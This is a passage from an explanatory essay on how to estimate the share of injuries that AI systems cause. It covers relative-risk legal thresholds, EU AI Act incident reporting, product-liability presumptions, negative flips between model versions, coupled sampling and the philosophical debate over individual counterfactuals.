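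The number two comes from the lower bound above. The bound is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, and it exceeds one half exactly when RR exceeds two. A valid relative risk above two therefore shows that the exposure caused most of the injuries among exposed people. However, a relative risk below two does not show that causation is improbable.

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 people are injured with a system and 20 of every 1,000 are injured without it. The relative risk is 1.5, and the system must have caused at least 10 of the 30 injuries, so the lower bound on the share it caused is one third. The share is exactly one third only if the system prevented no injuries. If it prevented six, it must have caused 16 of the 30, or more than half, to produce the same totals. If it prevented all 20 of the injuries that would have occurred without it, it caused all 30.

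The next table shows how much prevention would make causation more likely than not when p0 is 2%.

| Relative risk | p1 | Lowest probability of necessity | Benefit rate above which the system caused most of its users' injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | 4.0% | 50% | 0% |

A system that lowers the average risk, as in the first row, could still have caused most of the injuries among its users. To rule that out, a developer would need evidence that the system prevents the injury in no more than 1.2% of people. For a given relative risk, the more injuries a developer says its product prevents, the higher the estimate of how many it causes.

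Greenland and Robins have criticized the courts' use of relative risk (RR) since the 1980s. They distinguish the excess fraction, 1 − 1/RR, from the etiologic fraction, the share of exposed cases to which the exposure contributed. Courts want the etiologic fraction, but population data give the excess fraction. Greenland called the confusion between them a "methodologic error that has become a social problem" in the title of a 1999 article.

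Part of their criticism concerns timing and would apply even if an exposure never prevented any harm. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients go to hospital within a year, with or without an AI service, but bad advice from the service delays treatment and brings every admission forward from September to March. The relative risk after a year is 1.0, although the service contributed to all 20 early admissions. Counting admissions by June would reveal the effect, so a developer should compare outcomes at several dates. In slower diseases, researchers may not know which dates to choose, and some patients' outcomes may come earlier while others' come later.

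The rule is defensible for some exposures. If a chemical is known to cause a cancer and has no plausible way of preventing it, the excess fraction may be close to the truth, provided timing doesn't matter. But this assumes that the exposure helps no one, which is implausible for a clinical aid.

A fixed threshold also makes liability change abruptly. If the baseline is 20 injuries per 1,000 people, a relative risk of 1.9 means 38 injuries per 1,000 users. The system caused at least 18 of them, but the developer pays for none. At a relative risk of 2.1, there are 42 injuries, the system caused at least 22, and the developer pays for all 42. In 1984, the legal scholar David Rosenberg argued for liability in proportion to the probability of causation. That would remove the jump, but a court would still have to choose a probability from the range that the data allow.

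A relative risk above two is not always enough to show that an AI system caused a particular injury. The study may be biased, the estimate may be imprecise, or the claimant may differ from the average participant. In the earlier example of an assistant that distracts experienced workers and guides new ones, the overall relative risk is 1.0. Among experienced workers it is 3.0, so the assistant caused at least two thirds of their serious mistakes. Among new workers it is one third, so the lower bound on the share the assistant caused is zero. A court that used the overall figure would find no statistical support for an experienced worker's claim, even though the figure for experienced workers strongly supports it.

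### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious injuries. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects that the system caused it.

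The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation in 2025, uses a but-for test for causation. An incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The draft adds two weaker alternatives in brackets, under which it is enough that the harm was "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to have occurred. These two thresholds differ, since a 30% probability that the harm would not have occurred might count as a reasonable likelihood but would fail a test of more probable than not.

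The lower threshold better suits the purpose of the reports. The Commission wants an early warning system, and Article 73 lets providers submit an incomplete first report and investigate afterwards. If providers waited for a relative risk above two, they would often report nothing until many people had been injured. They may also be unable to calculate a relative risk for a first incident.

The draft also covers indirect causation. In one example, an AI system analyzes a medical image incorrectly and leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis. In another, a system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses them a loan. The draft does not extend causation to incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use. The medical examples have limited application, because Article 73 requires providers of AI systems that are medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights.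 Injuries fall under the rules on medical devices instead.

The draft's but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the AI system had worked properly, rather than if there had been no AI system. For example, a software fault might make an AI aid overlook a dangerous drug interaction that the doctor would also have missed without the aid. The fault caused the patient's injury, even though the patient is no worse off than with no aid. A trial of AI against no AI would give bounds for the comparison with no aid, but the draft's test requires a comparison with a working aid.

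In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The law firm Paul, Weiss's July overview of the Commission's AI Act guidelines (2026) mentions new documents on transparency and on classifying high-risk systems, but none on incidents.

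The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, delays the main requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The amendments did not postpone Article 73 by name, and it is outside Chapter III. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026.

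On a plain reading, the omnibus leaves the start date of Article 73 unchanged but delays much of its effect, so few providers may have to report yet. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates from the Act, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

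### Presumptions in the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Claimants can seek compensation for death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological damage, and some losses of property and data. They cannot claim under the directive for purely economic loss, such as the loss from a refused loan.

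Under Article 10, the claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court must presume one or more of these in the following situations.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
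| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The fourth row comes close to a judgment about the probability of necessity. The directive's preamble describes it as a case where, "based primarily on similar cases", the defect typically causes such damage. If a known fault makes an infusion pump deliver ten times the right dose, an overdosed patient need not prove that the fault caused the overdose.

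Legislators wrote the rule in the last row with complex technology in mind, and the preamble mentions machine learning. Claimants must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but they need not prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. They must still show that the defect is a likely cause. The preamble contrasts this with the usual national standard, which often requires a high degree of probability. Article 10 gives no percentage for "likely", so courts in different countries may require different probabilities.

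The defendant can rebut every presumption, but trial statistics will rarely be enough to do so. Suppose a trial found injury rates of 2.2% with the defective version of a system and 2.0% with a repaired version. The probability that the defect caused a given injury would then lie between 9% and 100%. Because that range extends to both sides of 50%, the figures alone could not establish whether the defect more likely than not caused the injury, and whichever party bore the burden of proof, claimant or developer, would lose if it relied on them.

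These presumptions do not make developers liable for everyone whom a system leaves worse off. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and it does not become defective just because a better product comes out later. A system could therefore harm some users, compared with having no system, without being defective.

### Injuries with two sufficient causes

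The but-for test has a well-known weakness when two errors are each enough to cause an injury. Suppose an AI system recommends a fatal dose of one drug while a nurse independently gives a fatal dose of another, and both drugs act at the same moment. The patient would have died even if only one of the errors had been made, so under the but-for test neither error caused the death. In a trial, this patient would count among those who do badly either way.

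*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a more elaborate test of causation, which lets an analyst change one event while holding some other facts as they actually were. The paper starts with a case of preemption, like the earlier one of the stolen golf clubs. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him anyway hits his body. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

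The same reasoning applies to their example of a military drone that bombs a camp of refugees whom rebels were about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, but the bombing killed them. Similarly, an AI system might miss a tumor that the doctor would also have missed if the doctor had read the scan. The doctor never read it, so the doctor's mistake never happened. Holding that fact fixed, the system's miss caused the missed diagnosis. Neither the harm rate measured against a human baseline nor the probability of necessity includes this patient. Knowing both figures exactly would therefore not be enough to work out how many injuries AI systems cause in this sense.

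With the two fatal doses, there is no similar fact to hold fixed, since both drugs took effect. The patient survives only if both the AI's error and the nurse's error are removed, so under the definition the two errors together are the cause and each is part of it. The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, reaches a similar result more directly by treating each of two simultaneous sufficient causes as a cause. The Commission's draft guidance has no such provision. Read literally, it would not treat the AI's error as causal, and if the second error came from another company's AI system, neither company would have to report the death. The Product Liability Directive does prevent a third party's act from reducing a manufacturer's liability, but only for damage that the defect also caused.

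Beckers and colleagues define an event as harmful to a person if it causes one outcome instead of a better one, and that outcome is worse than a default, meaning the level of wellbeing the person could reasonably expect. Their category of "strict harm" also requires that the alternative to the event would not have left the person even worse off.

Their example of an autonomous car shows that whether the car strictly harmed its driver can depend on what else it could have done. A stationary car blocks the highway ahead, and the autonomous car steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that steering into the fence was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would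 have swerved safely. The manufacturer's standard allows drivers ten seconds to respond, but the collision was eight seconds away. If Bob would have swerved safely in that time, the car strictly harmed him.

The choice of default causes similar disputes. In another example, an AI system misses an operable tumor that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened under a human diagnosis. The hospital answers that the system is more accurate than humans overall, so the fair comparison is with other results of the same policy. The definition does not settle who is right, but its authors regard this as an advantage because it shows exactly what the parties disagree about. This helps a court, but someone still has to choose the default and the list of options.

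### What investigating the case can add

An investigation can distinguish between injured users whom a trial's statistics group together. The simplest step is to find injuries that the system could not have caused. If the records show that a clinician had finished the treatment before the AI's advice appeared, that advice did not cause the injury.

Ruling out some injuries also strengthens the remaining claims. In the earlier example, there were 30 injuries per 1,000 users with the system and 20 per 1,000 under the baseline, so the trial shows that the system caused at least 10 of the 30. If investigators examine all 30 and find 12 in which the system had no opportunity to affect the outcome, the injuries it caused must be among the other 18. The probability of necessity for that group is therefore at least 10/18, or 56%. All 30 claims would fail under the relative-risk rule, even though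 the combined evidence shows that the system caused most of the 18 injuries. This calculation assumes that the trial's estimate is accurate and that the 12 exclusions are correct.

Investigators can also look for injuries with a distinctive form. Suppose a trial finds medication errors in 20 of every 1,000 patients, with or without an AI aid. With the aid, three of those errors are tenfold overdoses copied from its output, and without it none are. The relative risk is 1.0 for all errors, yet the trial implies that the aid caused all three overdoses. The same patients might have suffered a different medication error without the aid, so whether it caused their injury depends on whether "injury" means that overdose or any error. As with subgroups, a search through dozens of kinds of error will turn up some patterns by chance, so investigators need to check them in another set of cases.

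Other details can raise or lower the probability that the AI caused a particular person's injury. If a clinician wrote down a correct diagnosis and changed it after reading the AI's advice, that is strong evidence that the advice influenced the decision. If the patient was already too ill for the right treatment to help, bad advice may have made no difference to whether the patient died. Investigators can observe each step that happened, but they still have to predict what would have followed from different advice. Reviewers who already know that a patient died may also be too sure of the cause, so it helps to have them judge the quality of the decision before they learn the result.

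To reconstruct a case, investigators need records of the system's version, the information it received, its output, what the user saw and did next, and the time of each step. Article 73 requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft gives overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files as examples of changes to consider. Developers also have their own reason to keep such records, because under the European Union's liability directive, a court will presume a defect if a developer withholds evidence it had to disclose, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires.

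## Running the same case with and without the AI system

A developer can find out what different software would have advised in a given case, although nobody can replay the events that led to an injury with different advice. Two versions of an AI system can answer the same question without either answer affecting the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, contrasts this with people, who cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, and with medical treatments, which doctors cannot undo. If the outcome of interest is the answer itself, developers can see both outcomes for each case and count the cases that got worse.

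### Counting negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all inputs that are negative flips. If a wrong answer is the adverse outcome and the old version is the baseline, the negative flip rate is a harm rate for inputs instead of people.

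Suppose that two versions answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 900 right.

| | Old version wrong | Old version right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version wrong | 20 | 80 (negative flips) | 100 |
| New version right | 80 | 820 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two scores alone are consistent with any negative flip rate from zero to 10%. Pairing the answers shows that the rate is 8%, because it reveals how many questions both versions got wrong, which a trial does not determine. The versions differ on 160 questions despite their identical scores.

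Real models show the same pattern. Yan, Xiong and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would change 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong. From the accuracy figures alone, we could conclude only that this share is at most 21.7%.

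Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide the negative flips by the number of inputs that the old version got right, which would give 80/900, or 8.9%, in the table above. They studied six updates to small open language models released between 2023 and 2025. Average accuracy rose with every update, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but the new versions failed on some questions that the old ones had answered correctly. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

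Counting flips in a test does not show which answers will flip in use, where nobody has marked them. Sheng and Lu tried to predict the flips and send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This repairs some flips but loses some of the new version's improvements. Sending requests back clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe, by 1.8 points.

### Where the rerun stops

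The developer of AI Consult could give the same patient notes to two versions of the aid and compare their warnings. This could reveal a wrong answer, but not whether it injured the patient, because the clinician treats the patient only once, after reading one version's warnings. In the earlier study of chatbots as medical assistants, the models rarely missed every relevant condition on their own, but people using them usually did. Rerunning the models alone would therefore have missed most of the failures.

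Even a conversation is hard to replay. A user's second message responds to the system's first answer, so if a new version answers differently, the recorded second message may no longer make sense.

Comparing outputs can still put an upper limit on the share of people harmed, as with the earlier aid that could affect patients only through the clinician's choice of treatment. If an aid works only through a green, yellow or red signal, and the old and new versions show the same signal for 97% of patients, switching versions can harm at most 3% of them. That 3% must include patients whose signal changed from wrong to right, because a correct signal can also lead to harm. The method is less useful for free text, because two versions rarely produce identical text. It also cannot compare using an AI system with using none, because without the system there is no output to compare.

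### When the system answers at random

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same version may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Developers who compare only a single pair of runs can therefore mistake chance for a change in the model.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, single runs showed 329 questions changing between right and wrong, but the repeated runs showed no reliable change for 83 of them. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions whose chance of a correct answer had reliably changed. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, the net result of reliable improvement on 15.3% of questions and decline on 12.7%. However, the number of declines is weak evidence, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce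 as many.

More runs do not completely remove the problem, because the negative flip rate also depends on how the tester pairs the runs. Suppose both versions have a 90% chance of answering a question correctly. If they use separate random numbers, the old version is right and the new one wrong in 90% × 10% = 9% of pairs, even if the "new" version is an exact copy of the old one. If the two copies share their random numbers, they always give the same answer, and the rate is zero. A tester could also pair the runs so that the two versions are never wrong together, which gives a rate of 10%.

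All three figures describe the same two models and differ only in the coupling, the rule for how two outcomes with known separate probabilities occur together. The tester chooses the coupling when testing software, whereas in a trial it is an unknown fact about people, if it is a fact at all.

### Sharing the random numbers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a program called a sampler picks one. One common sampler uses the Gumbel-max method. It draws a random number for each token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

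In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) reuse these random numbers to work out what a model would have written if an earlier token had been different. For example, they change a story's heroine from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve and let the model continue with the original random numbers. They point out that another sampler could produce exactly the same token probabilities but a different alternative story, so the probabilities alone do not determine what the model would have written.

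*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to comparisons between models. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the old version of a model gives the right one with probability 60% and the new version with probability 70%. Let U be the random number for the wrong answer minus the random number for the right one. The old version is right when U is below ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the new version is right when U is below ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If both versions use the same U, the new one is right whenever the old one is.

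| | Shared random numbers | Separate random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the old version, wrong with the new | 0% | 18% |
| Wrong with the old version, right with the new | 10% | 28% |
| Gain in accuracy | 10 points | 10 points |

The gain in accuracy doesn't depend on the coupling, just as the average effect in a trial doesn't depend on how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are related. Using the same random numbers for both models makes the gain easier to measure, because luck affects both in the same way and largely cancels. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer answers to reach the same conclusions. The reduction was largest for similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

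How often one model beats another depends on the coupling, meaning how the random numbers used to generate their answers are related. In one experiment, six versions of Llama answered 500 questions from users, and GPT-4o judged the answers in pairs. The original 8-billion-parameter model tied for first with a compressed copy when the models used separate random numbers, but came first alone when they shared them.

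Developers need to control the sampler to use this method. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation that used matching seeds, the starting values for random number generators, in the runs it compared. The seeds did not control the randomness on the model providers' servers, where answers varied slightly even at the setting meant to remove chance. Reusing one seed for a whole test pushed a model's answers to different multiple-choice questions toward the same letters in an experiment in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026). A tester should therefore use the same seed for the two versions but a new one for each question.

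Sharing random numbers is a convenient way to couple the two versions' outputs, but nothing about the models makes that coupling the true one. A tester can avoid choosing a coupling by running both versions on every question many times, estimating each version's chance of error on each question, and applying Kallus's bounds with the question as the recorded characteristic. In the following invented example, both versions are again 90% accurate.

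| Questions | Old version's error rate | New version's error rate | Lowest flip rate | Flip rate with separate draws | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (80% of questions) | 5% | 5% | 0% | 4.75% | 5% |
| New version worse (10%) | 10% | 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| New version better (10%) | 50% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| All questions | 10% | 10% | 4% | 8.8% | 10% |

The negative flip rate is at least 4% under any coupling, so the developer can attribute at least that much to the update. Separate draws would produce a rate of 8.8%, but the additional 4.8 percentage points are chance disagreement, mostly on questions where nothing has changed.

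### What an experiment can sample directly

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out which experiments can combine two conditions in one case, and some can even when people are involved. They call a counterfactual quantity realizable if some sequence of physical actions would draw samples of it. The samples must show how the outcomes occur together in the same unit, such as a patient, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also requires. The two arms of a trial don't meet this condition because they contain different people.

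The analysis assumes that a unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. Experimenters can still change the input to one mechanism and leave the others alone, a procedure called counterfactual randomization. Suppose auditors want to know whether an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage is biased against red cars. They can recolor the cars in the footage, so that the AI system responds to the edited color while each driver's speed still reflects the real one. Giving red cars to randomly chosen drivers would not answer the question, because the color may also change how fast people drive.

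Another example is a college that uses one AI model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for scholarships. The college can send both models the same CV under names that suggest different races. For the same applicant, it then sees one model's decision under one perceived race and the other model's decision under a different one.

Raghavan and Bareinboim test whether a quantity is realizable by tracing each outcome in it back through its causes. If the same variable would have to occur under two different conditions, no experiment can sample the quantity. The college's experiment passes this test because admission and scholarship are separate decisions. Comparing two software versions passes too, because each version is a separate mechanism that runs once. The pair Y(1) and Y(0) always fails because it requires the same person's outcome under both conditions.

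Recording people's intended choices before randomizing, as described earlier, is also a form of counterfactual randomization. It lets researchers learn what someone would choose and still assign them the opposite action. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) argued that no experiment could do this, but that is true only if researchers wait until the person has acted.

A better calculation cannot remove this limit. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that researchers who assume only a causal diagram cannot identify a counterfactual quantity exactly unless an experiment could in principle sample it. They would need a further assumption, such as monotonicity, to identify the harm rate. Counterfactual randomization can still narrow the range of possible values for some quantities that it cannot identify.

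### Simulated patients

Developers can treat a simulated patient, reset the simulator, change the treatment and compare the two outcomes, which gives them an exact harm rate for the simulated population. But *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) shows that two simulators can make identical predictions and still give different harm rates.

In the example, patients receive treatment A or treatment B, enter one of three health states, and then all get the same follow-up care. Under either treatment, a third of patients enter each state, and half of the patients in every state have the adverse outcome. One simulator could produce these figures by assuming that half of the patients would have the adverse outcome in every state and the other half would have it in none. Switching treatments would then never change anyone's outcome, so the harm rate would be zero.

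In another simulator, each patient would do badly in one or two of the three states, and the two treatments always lead to different states. The table shows patients who would enter state 1 under treatment A and state 2 under treatment B. The six types of patient in its rows are equally common.

| States in which the patient would do badly | Outcome with A (state 1) | Outcome with B (state 2) | Effect of A compared with B |
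|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adverse | Fine | Harmed |
| 2 | Fine | Adverse | Helped |
| 3 | Fine | Fine | None |
| 1 and 2 | Adverse | Adverse | None |
| 1 and 3 | Adverse | Fine | Harmed |
| 2 and 3 | Fine | Adverse | Helped |

Treatment A harms two of the six kinds of patient, so the harm rate is one third, and the same is true for any other pair of states. Comparing either simulator's predictions with trial results would not show which harm rate is right.

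The outcomes alone would allow a harm rate of up to 50%, since p1 and p0 are both 50%. The three states lower the limit to one third. A patient has only two possible outcomes, so at least two of the three states must lead to the same outcome, and switching between those two states doesn't change what happens to the patient.

This lower limit depends on two assumptions. One is that the states a patient would enter are unrelated to how the patient would respond in them. A lasting trait such as frailty could violate this by affecting both. The other is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the state. Qi and Xiong let analysts relax each assumption by a stated amount, which they call a budget. The budget ρ limits how far the states and responses depart from independence, and the budget δ limits the share of patients in any state who would respond differently there because of their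 first treatment. In the example,

highest harm rate = min(1/2, 1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2)

If both budgets are 5%, the limit rises from 33.3% to 38.3%. Once the budgets add up to one third, the limit is back at 50%, and knowing about the states no longer helps. As with the correlation in the earlier sensitivity analysis, ordinary data generally cannot determine either budget, so the analyst has to justify them some other way.

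Qi and Xiong also reported mostly null results from two public simulators. EpiCare simulates courses of treatment for patients who can have lasting individual traits. In 60 configurations with those traits switched on, each with about a million simulated patients, Qi and Xiong found almost no dependence between the stages. In a widely used sepsis simulator, the treatments they compared lead to no shared states except those where the outcome is already certain. The argument about three shared states therefore did not narrow the range any further than comparing the states in pairs did.

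These results make the problem look less serious for the two simulators than the constructed example suggests. But they describe only the simulators' code, which nobody can check against real patients' paired outcomes. Developers who use a language model to simulate users have the same difficulty. They can give the same simulated user two versions of a product, but the programmer's choice of random numbers partly determines how many users appear to be harmed.

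### Testing the same person twice

Researchers can also test real people in a crossover test, where each person uses the AI system in one period and the baseline in another, in random order. The researchers see two outcomes per person, but they can treat them as Y(1) and Y(0) only if the person's condition is stable and the first period doesn't affect the second.

Raghavan and Bareinboim explain why these assumptions may fail even for a reversible treatment. An antidote may remove a drug from a patient's body, but the patient may have developed a tolerance to the drug. They regard a second test on that patient as equivalent to a test on a new patient whose characteristics are unknown.

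The assumptions are most plausible when the case does not change. A radiologist can read the same scans with and without an AI aid, several weeks apart, and the main risk is that the radiologist remembers some of them. A crossover test of AI tutoring would be much harder to interpret, because students cannot unlearn what the tutor taught them in the first period. METR's experiment observed the same software developers with and without AI, but never on the same task.

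Carry-over can make a useful system look harmful. Suppose an AI assistant teaches workers a shortcut that they keep using after they lose access to the assistant. Workers who had the assistant first then make fewer mistakes in the second period than if they had never used it, so the comparison understates the assistant's benefit. A longer gap between the periods would reduce carry-over from fatigue, but not from learning. Researchers can look for an average carry-over effect by comparing workers who had the assistant first with those who had it second, but this will not show which workers were affected.

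Chance causes errors even if both assumptions hold. Suppose every worker has a 20% risk of missing a deadline in any week, with or without the assistant. If each worker spends one week with the assistant and one without it, 16% of workers (20% × 80%) will miss a deadline only in the week with the assistant. A researcher who counted them as harmed would report a harm rate of 16% for an assistant that has no effect. Comparing two weeks without the assistant would reveal the mistake, because 16% of workers would also miss a deadline only in the second week.

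With many periods per person, researchers could estimate each worker's risk under both conditions and calculate bounds, as with repeated exam questions. The outcome must be mild enough to repeat and common enough to count. At a risk of 2% per week, a worker would have the outcome about once in 50 weeks under each condition, so researchers would learn little about that worker even from a two-year test.

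## Whether a true harm rate exists and whether decisions should use it

The workers in the last example each have a 20% risk of missing a deadline in any week, with or without an AI assistant. Suppose one of them uses the assistant this week and misses a deadline. If lateness is partly a matter of chance, there may be no fact about whether that worker would have missed it without the assistant. Without such facts, the harm rate would have no definite value for trials to reveal. People who disagree about whether a true harm rate exists also tend to disagree about whether anyone should base decisions on harm rates.

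### Fixed outcomes for each person

One view is that the worker had a fixed outcome under each condition, and that "chance" refers to details nobody recorded, such as how the worker slept. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) quotes a passage in which Tian and Pearl took this position. They attributed the randomness in data to ignorance of the study's exact conditions, including each person's physiology, history and "mental and spiritual attitude".

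Judea Pearl's method gives each person a hidden response variable that determines their outcome under every option. With two options and a yes-or-no outcome, this variable has four possible values, which are the four response types. Different mixtures of these types can fit the same trial results, but on this view one of them is the true mixture, so the harm rate exists even if nobody can ever learn it.

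The statistician Philip Dawid has objected since 2000 that being able to write down such a variable does not show that it corresponds to anything in the world. Pearl once wrote that the variable might stand either for a person's identity, such as a name, or for the person's relevant characteristics. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez replied in 2012 that these are very different things, since a name is only a label and does not explain why someone would be late in one case and not in the other. If the variable stood for real characteristics, anyone who measured them could predict the outcome without error. Dawid and Didelez called this a very strong assumption of determinism and found it odd to build a general theory of causality on it. Dawid holds that where no such characteristics exist, a statement about what would otherwise have happened to a person has no meaning.

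Beckers agrees with Dawid about determinism and adds that chance can remain in a model even if the world is deterministic. Suppose the most detailed possible description of a system has a hundred states, and each state fixes the outcome. A coarser description records only whether the system is in state 1. If it is, the outcome is certain, and if not, several outcomes are possible. Adding a second variable to the coarse description would not restore certainty, because that variable would have to be able to change while the system stayed in state 1, and state 1 has no finer detail that could change. The concepts in medicine and social science are far coarser, and for many of them, such as inflation, nobody has decided how they relate to a microscopic description.

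### Two risks for each person

The alternative is to give each person two risks instead of two outcomes: r1 is a person's risk of the adverse outcome with the AI system, and r0 is the same person's risk under the baseline. Statisticians call these stochastic potential outcomes. Neyman and two colleagues allowed for them in 1935, and Sander Greenland (1987), Robins and Greenland (2000) and VanderWeele and Robins (2012) developed them for causal questions. The average of r1 over everyone is p1 and the average of r0 is p0, so the average effect in a trial keeps the same meaning.

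The harm rate is less straightforward because a person's two risks do not determine which chance events would have gone together. The table shows three possibilities for the workers.

| How the chance events pair up | Late only with the assistant | Late only without it |
|---|---|---|
| The same bad luck would strike in both cases | 0% | 0% |
| Luck in one case is unrelated to luck in the other | 16% | 16% |
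| No worker would be late in both cases | 20% | 20% |

This is the coupling problem from the comparison of two software versions, but here nobody controls the random numbers. Even a complete list of everyone's two risks would leave the harm rate in a range. We can calculate it with Kallus's bounds by treating each person as a separate group:

E[max(0, r1 − r0)] ≤ harm rate ≤ E[min(r1, 1 − r0)]

The lower bound adds up the increases in risk, ignores the decreases, and doesn't depend on how the chance events pair up. It is zero for the workers, which fits the intuition that an assistant harms nobody if it doesn't change anyone's risk. Someone who doubts that people have fixed outcomes could therefore use the lower bound as the measure of harm.

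A trial cannot measure the sum of the increases in risk either, because it never reveals both of one person's risks. In the AI Consult trial, that sum could be anything from 0.2% to 2.2% of patients, the same range as for the harm rate with fixed outcomes. The ranges are the same because the data cannot rule out that every patient's risks are either zero or 100%. Dropping the assumption that outcomes are fixed therefore changes what the range means but does not narrow it.

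### Beckers's compromise

The statisticians who developed stochastic potential outcomes usually handled the pairing of a person's two outcomes by assuming independence. Robins and Greenland assumed that, once we know a person's two risks, the outcome under one option provides no further information about the outcome under the other. VanderWeele and Robins worked with sufficient causes, which are combinations of conditions that produce an outcome. They gave each combination a random element that determines whether it produces the outcome on a particular occasion, and considered what follows if these elements are independent. Dawid suggested a similar assumption in 2000 for models that include every relevant cause.

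Beckers turns these suggestions into a general theory. He agrees with Dawid that we should not assume determinism, and with Pearl that statements about what would have happened can still have definite probabilities. The theory applies to models in which every variable stands for a real property and no cause of any outcome is missing. It also requires the Markov condition, under which a variable's direct causes account for its statistical links with every variable it does not affect. In such a model a person's potential outcomes are independent, so the probability that the system harms the person is r1(1 − r0). If the person has already had the adverse outcome with the system, the probability that it would not have happened under the baseline is 1 − r0.

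For the workers, this independence gives a harm rate of 16% and implies that 80% of those who were late with the assistant would have been on time without it. The 80% is plausible, since workers without the assistant are on time in four out of five weeks. But the assistant did not change any worker's risk of being late, so it is harder to accept that it harmed anyone. Beckers describes the independence as an artificial device that stops the outcome that did not happen from adding anything to the description of the world. The 16% therefore results from a convention for handling chance, and a developer who reported it as the harm done by a product would mislead people.

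The conditions are also demanding, and Beckers expects them to hold mainly for systems that people have built, such as manufacturing processes and computer programs, including AI models. A clinical trial, by contrast, records only a few of the causes of a patient's recovery. The simulation by Wu and colleagues showed that assuming independence among people who are alike only in their recorded traits can double the apparent harm rate.

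### Russian roulette and the snakebite

The difference between fixed outcomes and risks matters most when a decision depends on harm. In the game of Russian roulette described earlier, a player can replace a 1/6 risk of death with a 1/7 risk in a separate game, and obviously should. Gelman and Mikhaeil apply a rule under which killing someone counts twice as much as saving someone. The new game scores −1 if it kills a player who would have survived the old one, and +1/2 if it saves a player whom the old one would have killed. With fixed outcomes, 5 in 42 players are in the first position and 6 in 42 are in the second, so the expected score of switching is

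1/2 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

The score is negative, so the rule tells the player to stay with the more dangerous game.

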